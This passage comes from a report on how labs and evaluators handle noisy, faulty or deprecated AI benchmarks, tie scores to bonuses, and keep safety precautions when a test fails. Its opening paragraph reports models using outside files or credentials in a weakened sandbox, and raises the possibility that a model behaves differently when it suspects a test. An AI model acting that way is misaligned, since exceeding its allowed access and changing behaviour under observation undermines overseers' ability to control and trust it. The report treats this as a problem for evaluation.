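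Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 acts differently when it notices a test, but the possibility affects how to read its other results. Help Net Security (2026) reports that in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computer environment for testing), Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for the older Mythos 5. Telling 3.1 from 3.3 percent would take about 60,000 scenarios per model, so that gap is probably noise. The drop from 39 percent is much too large to be noise, but Mythos 5.2's suspicion that it was being tested could account for part of it.

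### Repeating the measurement and printing the range

A lab can deal with noise before it ties a reward to a score. Suppose it promises a team $500,000 if the team's coding agent gains 2 points on a 500-problem benchmark within a quarter. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the score of an unchanged agent typically varies by 1.5 points from run to run. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. The table shows how often the team would win the bonus under four rules.

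| Rule | Chance of a bonus if nothing improved | Chance if the agent really gained 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| One run before and one after, pay for 2 points | 17% | 50% |
| The same, but the team tries five equally good variants and reports the best | 44% | 83% |
| Nine runs before and nine after, pay for an average gain of 2 points | Under 1% | 50% |
| Nine runs before and nine after, pay for an average gain of 1.4 points | 2% | 80% |

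Under the first rule, the lab would pay an average of about $86,000 a quarter to a team that had achieved nothing, and a team that had earned the bonus would miss it half the time. Repeating the runs solves the first problem. To solve the second, the lab also has to lower the threshold, because a real gain of exactly 2 points will measure below 2 half the time however many runs the lab averages. The last rule needs 18 runs of 500 problems. At $5 an attempt, those 9,000 attempts would cost $45,000, less than the lab would waste on bonuses under the first rule.

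Repeated runs only establish a gain on those 500 problems. A team could tune its agent to them and get the same gain every time. Wohnig and colleagues propose keeping the questions secret, running every model under the same conditions in a sealed environment, and replacing a fixed share of the questions each round. Their system, PeerBench, is a prototype and has yet to demonstrate most of its advantages. They also acknowledge that private tests give a lot of power to whoever writes and scores them.

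Once a lab or evaluator has an error range, it should publish it and treat scores it cannot separate as tied. Arena already publishes error ranges. On February 12, 2026, it scored the top two models for building websites at 1,567 plus or minus 17 and 1,560 plus or minus 15, and gave both a possible rank of first or second (Arena, 2026). The 7-point gap was about 0.6 standard errors. The table still numbered the models 1 and 2, and a company would use that number in an announcement.

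One weakness of declaring ties is that a poorly measured model ties with more rivals. In December 2025, LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2025) listed a model with 1,647 votes whose true rank could be anywhere from second to fifth. Another model scored one point lower but had 4,468 votes, and its range was second to fourth. If a lab paid its team for a tie, the team would do best to release the model with as few votes as possible. Requiring a minimum number of votes would prevent this.

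### Fixing the criteria and choosing the auditors

A lab that decides when to drop a benchmark only after seeing its own scores can appear to have timed the decision to suit itself. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers plan a benchmark's withdrawal when they create it. The paper also suggests seven grounds for deprecating a benchmark, which means formally notifying people that they should stop using all or part of it.

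| Ground for deprecation | Example | Noise or bias |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores bunch near the maximum | Noise decides more of the ranking |
| Contamination | Models have memorized answers | Bias |
| Statistical bias | A model passes a test for rare faults by always answering "no fault" | Bias |
| Annotation errors | 57% of the virology questions checked in a general knowledge test had errors | Mostly bias |
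| Obsolete task | Unscrambling letters counts as much as causal reasoning | Bias |
| Outdated assumptions | The test asks for one fact from a long text, while real users need several | Bias |
| Changes in meaning | Language or social conventions have moved on | Bias |

The last column, which is an addition to San Joaquin and colleagues' framework, shows that only saturation is mainly about noise, and even that ground would miss a benchmark that is noisy because it is small. A lab could add its own rule, such as withdrawing a benchmark from bonus decisions if its reliability among the top five models falls below 0.70. San Joaquin and colleagues set no numerical limits for their grounds and prefer something closer to case law, in which past decisions guide later ones. That is flexible, but it leaves room for argument whenever a lab dislikes a result. A numerical limit is harder to dispute,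 provided the lab also fixes the formula. One change in method can move Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index from 0.03 to 0.85.

The framework has three phases: assessment, reporting and notification. During assessment, the benchmark's developers or an outside body regularly check for these faults and ask users what they have noticed. The report gives the reasons for the decision, a timetable, any replacement and advice on how to read old results. Notification means posting the notice where people found the benchmark and telling important users directly. If an outside body makes the decision, anyone who disagrees can appeal. The appeals process needs at least a contact person, a deadline and the option of withdrawing only the faulty part. San Joaquin and colleagues want independent experts to review appeals.

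The report includes a partly fictional notice for the original SWE-bench as an illustration. The notice, issued in May 2025, withdraws the faulty problems from that November and sends users to SWE-bench Verified. In reality, OpenAI, which made Verified, abandoned it in February 2026, so a lab that followed the notice exactly would have had about three months on the new benchmark. Naming a replacement is therefore of little use unless someone has audited it as carefully as the original.

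Auditors should have nothing to gain from the score. San Joaquin and colleagues note that labs have little reason to retire benchmarks on which their models look good, and that benchmark makers may want to protect their earlier work and reputation. Audits have become easier now that AI agents can do part of the work. In OpenAI's review of Pro, the engineers' judgments overlapped 74 percent of the time with the categories the agents had flagged, and "not broken" was not the engineers' most common verdict on any of the suspect problems.

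Independence does not make auditors accurate. Brownback and Kuhn found that neutral third parties were no better at ignoring luck than those with a stake in the outcome. Outside auditors also depend on the lab for data and sometimes for income. Labs could pay for audits through a common fund, which would make auditors less dependent on any one lab's money, but auditors would still see only what each lab chose to share.

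### Running both metrics, then switching

Dual running means reporting the old and new metrics side by side for a set period. METR did something like this in January 2026, when it published old and new time horizons for the same models, so readers could see how much of a model's apparent progress came from the change of tasks. Version numbers serve the same purpose, and San Joaquin and colleagues want the version number next to the benchmark's name wherever anyone quotes a score.

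A lab should compare scores on the old and new benchmarks across a wide range of models, where reliability is higher. If both benchmarks have a reliability of 0.24 among the top five models, as in an earlier example, their rankings of those five will correlate at only about 0.24 even if they measure exactly the same ability. A lab could mistake this low correlation for evidence that the new benchmark measures something different.

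The new benchmark may also favor some models. Wohnig and colleagues criticize Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, because its makers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. If models A and B can each solve half of all questions, a test built only from questions that A solves and B fails will give A 100 percent and B zero, though they are equally able. A replacement that a lab builds from questions that today's models fail will be biased against those models in the same way, so newer models will seem to have improved more than they have.

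A common switch date helps only with metrics that labs share. Each lab can change its own bonus formula next quarter without its rivals' permission. For public scores, the main support for agreeing on a date comes from the end of LIBOR and the polls in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the European Union's AI Office could keep a list of deprecated benchmarks for dangerous abilities, and that companies selling models in the EU would have to update their documents by a deadline. If a regulator set the date, rival companies would also not need to make an agreement that might break competition law. Enforcement is the weak point, as the continued use of SWE-bench Verified showed.

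Finally, people should keep what they have already earned. Suppose the coding team won its $500,000 bonus in two of the past four quarters, and auditors then find the benchmark faulty. The lab could let the team keep the $1 million and pay it a flat $250,000 a quarter, its average, for two quarters while it compares the old benchmark with a new one. The team would then have no financial reason to prefer either benchmark. The lab gives up some incentive for half a year, which matters little if the old bonus mostly rewarded luck.

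The financial protection should end on the day the lab announces the audit. If it lasted until the switch, teams would have months to chase easy gains on a benchmark they knew was about to disappear. Protecting the money will not satisfy people who care more about their rank. If the identity explanation is right, people who set records on the old benchmark would still resist, and the lab might do better to keep the old results on display with their dates.

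### Dropping a test the lab is failing

All of this makes metrics easier to revise, but a lab could also use it to drop tests it fails. OpenAI retracted Pro the day before it released a model that trailed on Pro, and such timing can look self-serving even when the faults are real. Honest audits can still mislead if the lab chooses which benchmarks to audit. Suppose ten benchmarks are equally faulty and a lab leads on six. If it audits only the other four and rightly withdraws them, it will lead on every benchmark that remains. Auditing benchmarks on a fixed schedule or choosing them by lot would prevent this. Dual running also helps, because a lab that has to publish both the old and new scores for six months cannot hide a bad score by switching metrics.

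For product benchmarks that is probably enough, since the worst result is misleading advertising and some wasted bonuses. A safety metric needs a stricter rule because a mistake can lead a lab to release a dangerous model. The lab may drop a faulty test at any time, but it should keep the precaution that the test triggered until someone has validated a replacement test.

Finding that a test is worthless is not evidence that the model is safe. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its new model could help with a serious attack, then raises the figure to 40 percent after the model does well on a test of that ability. If an audit finds that the test is pure noise, the lab's estimate returns to 10 percent, not zero. Even at 10 percent, if an attack would do 100 units of damage and the safeguards cost 3, dropping them would save 3 units but add 10 units of expected damage.

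San Joaquin and colleagues' framework has no such rule. Its reports name a replacement only if one exists. In one of its scenarios, a safety institute withdraws a test of whether models can help make controlled chemicals and informs the test's developers afterward. The institute has a good reason, to keep its monitoring accurate, but a lab that had based its safeguards on that test could take the notice as permission to remove them.

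Under the stricter rule, a change that adds a precaution could take effect at once, but one that removes a precaution would have to wait for validation and any appeal. Outside evaluators could validate a replacement metric by checking that it detects the ability in models known to have it, including one that researchers trained for this check. Where an estimate has a wide range, the lab would act on the dangerous end. If the limit had been 8 hours, both of METR's estimates for Opus 4.5 would have triggered the safeguards.

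The rule should also stop labs from repeating a test until they pass, because repetition reduces noise only if the lab counts every run. If a test misses a dangerous ability 20 percent of the time, a lab that runs it up to five times and stops at the first pass has a 67 percent chance of clearing a dangerous model.

A strict rule has two drawbacks. A faulty test could keep a harmless model off the market or burden researchers with safeguards they don't need. Labs might also hesitate to adopt new safety tests if they knew that every alarm would be hard to cancel. A deadline for validating the replacement would limit the first problem, provided the precaution stays in place if the lab misses the deadline. The second is harder to avoid, which is a reason to have regulators or several labs together choose the tests.

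The same reasoning applies when a faulty test has given a reassuring result. If a lab released a model without safeguards because the model scored below a limit, and an audit then finds that the test marks correct answers wrong on a quarter of its problems, the low score no longer justifies leaving the safeguards off. The lab should add them while it looks for a better test, even though no measurement has yet shown that the model is dangerous.
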